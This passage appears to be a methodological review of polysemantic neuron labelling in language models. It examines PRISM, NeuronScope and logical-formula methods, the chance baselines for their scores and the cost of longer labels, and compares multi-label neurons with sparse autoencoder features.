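The scores in the "best of five" column are higher partly because a method with five attempts is more likely to get one high score by luck. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five wrong labels still averaged 0.65, about the same as the real single labels. The average wrong label scored 0.52. PRISM's best label is therefore 0.20 above its chance level, while the single label is about 0.12 above its own. This comparison still favours PRISM, but by much less than the raw scores of 0.85 and 0.64 suggest.

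The best label's score is also a poor guide to the rest of the list. For GPT-2 XL, the overall average is 0.65, so the other four labels must average 0.60. Someone reading all five labels can't tell which is best without running the test.

PRISM's labels also depend on which part of the activation range it samples. Labels from the top quarter of GPT-2 XL activations scored as well as those from the top 1%, with a best-of-five average of 0.85. Labels from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, barely better than wrong labels.

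### A person labels the same clusters

One of PRISM's developers labelled the five clusters for each of six units without seeing Gemini's labels. The developer also rated each unit on an 11-point scale from 0 (polysemantic) to 1 (monosemantic).

Gemini labeled almost every cluster of one unit "units of time", and the person wrote "time measurements". For a more mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL, both Gemini and the person mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the person also wrote "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". Gemini's labels were generally longer and more often described the context of the active words.

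Kopf and colleagues report a high correlation between the person's ratings and PRISM's similarity scores. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six units, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.99. PRISM had also sorted the texts into five groups before the person saw them, so the comparison doesn't show whether someone sorting the texts from scratch would find the same groups, or even the same number of groups.

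### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of a neuron's top-activating examples. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol '#'", and a program groups similar conditions and picks one from each group.

Next, NeuronScope revises each label. It gives GPT-4o the label's simulation score, and GPT-4o writes eight new versions. NeuronScope keeps the best version and repeats the process up to five times.

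The researchers tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Revision raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62. But the comparison was between NeuronScope and a version without revision that used the same number of labels, so the gain is evidence for revising labels, not for using several. The gain may also be too high if the researchers used the same texts to choose among up to 40 candidates and to compute the final score, because the best candidate would score highest partly by luck.

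The only comparison between NeuronScope and a single-label method consists of example descriptions. For one neuron, the single-label method gave the names of particular US cities, such as Rolla and Corvallis. NeuronScope produced three labels: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The third label includes nearly everything in the first two, so the labels conflict about how much the neuron responds to and don't show that it has three meanings.

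### The costs of longer labels

The more labels a unit is given, the more likely it is that one will match by chance. If the scores of wrong labels follow a bell curve, the PRISM figures imply that the best of ten wrong labels would average about 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the best of five. A fair test has to compare the best of a unit's labels with the best of an equal number of wrong labels.

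Logical formulas have a related problem. Adding a concept with "or" raises the IoU whenever the ratio of correct to incorrect pixels it adds exceeds the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, a new concept can improve the formula even if about 94% of the pixels it adds don't activate the neuron. The remaining 6% is still well above chance, because only 0.5% of all pixels count as active, but formulas can end up including concepts that are only loosely related to the neuron.

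Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide a unit's activity. PRISM always makes five clusters, so it gives five labels even to a unit with one meaning, and too few to a unit with eight. Kopf and colleagues leave other numbers to future work. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because adding more mostly produced repeated labels. NeuronScope doesn't fix the number of meanings in advance, but the number still depends on how GPT-4o splits the descriptions. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the other two models. That could reflect a real difference between the models or just more varied descriptions.

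Even a correct list of labels doesn't show whether a unit is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas found a neuron labeled "cradle or bus or fire escape", which seem like three unrelated concepts. The pictures all had vertical rails, but the set of concepts available for labeling didn't include rails. Of the 88 neurons they judged to have a coherent meaning, 28 had labels whose words were not obviously related. A person has to look at the examples to tell such a neuron from one that responds to unrelated things.

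Giving a unit multiple labels can also take more computation. PRISM takes about nine minutes per unit on a high-end AI chip, so labelling all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take one chip about five years. Linear Explanations takes about four seconds per neuron after some preparation.

### Replacing the unit instead

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition so that each feature needs only one label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2024) examined 50 random neurons and 50 random sparse features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were significantly harder to interpret, which agrees with the blinded ratings of neurons and sparse features. The researchers did not test whether giving each neuron several labels would have made the neurons as clear as the features.

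The PRISM results seem to suggest the opposite, since labels for neurons scored higher than labels for sparse features, but the neurons and features came from different models. The labels within each set were also most alike for Gemma 2's features, which suggests that these features were less polysemantic.

The test may also have put sparse features at a disadvantage. The published formula counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse feature often has zero activation on both texts. Suppose a feature is active on 40% of the texts written for its label and on no random texts. The formula gives it a score of 0.40, which looks worse than chance, whereas counting ties as half would give 0.70. PRISM's sampling is another problem for rare features, because if a feature is active in only 0.1% of texts, 90% of the sample from the top 1% will be texts that don't activate it.

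None of these studies uses the same test to compare neurons that have several labels with sparse features, with one label each, from the same model. So it is unclear which remedy describes a model better for the same amount of reading.

Using sparse features still requires choosing how many concepts to separate. Zhang and Wang point out that an autoencoder with too few features must omit or merge concepts, while one with too many has unused or duplicate features. Some sparse features may also need more than one label. Haider and colleagues applied their ranges to sparse features and found that suppressing only a concept's range harmed other concepts less than suppressing the whole feature.
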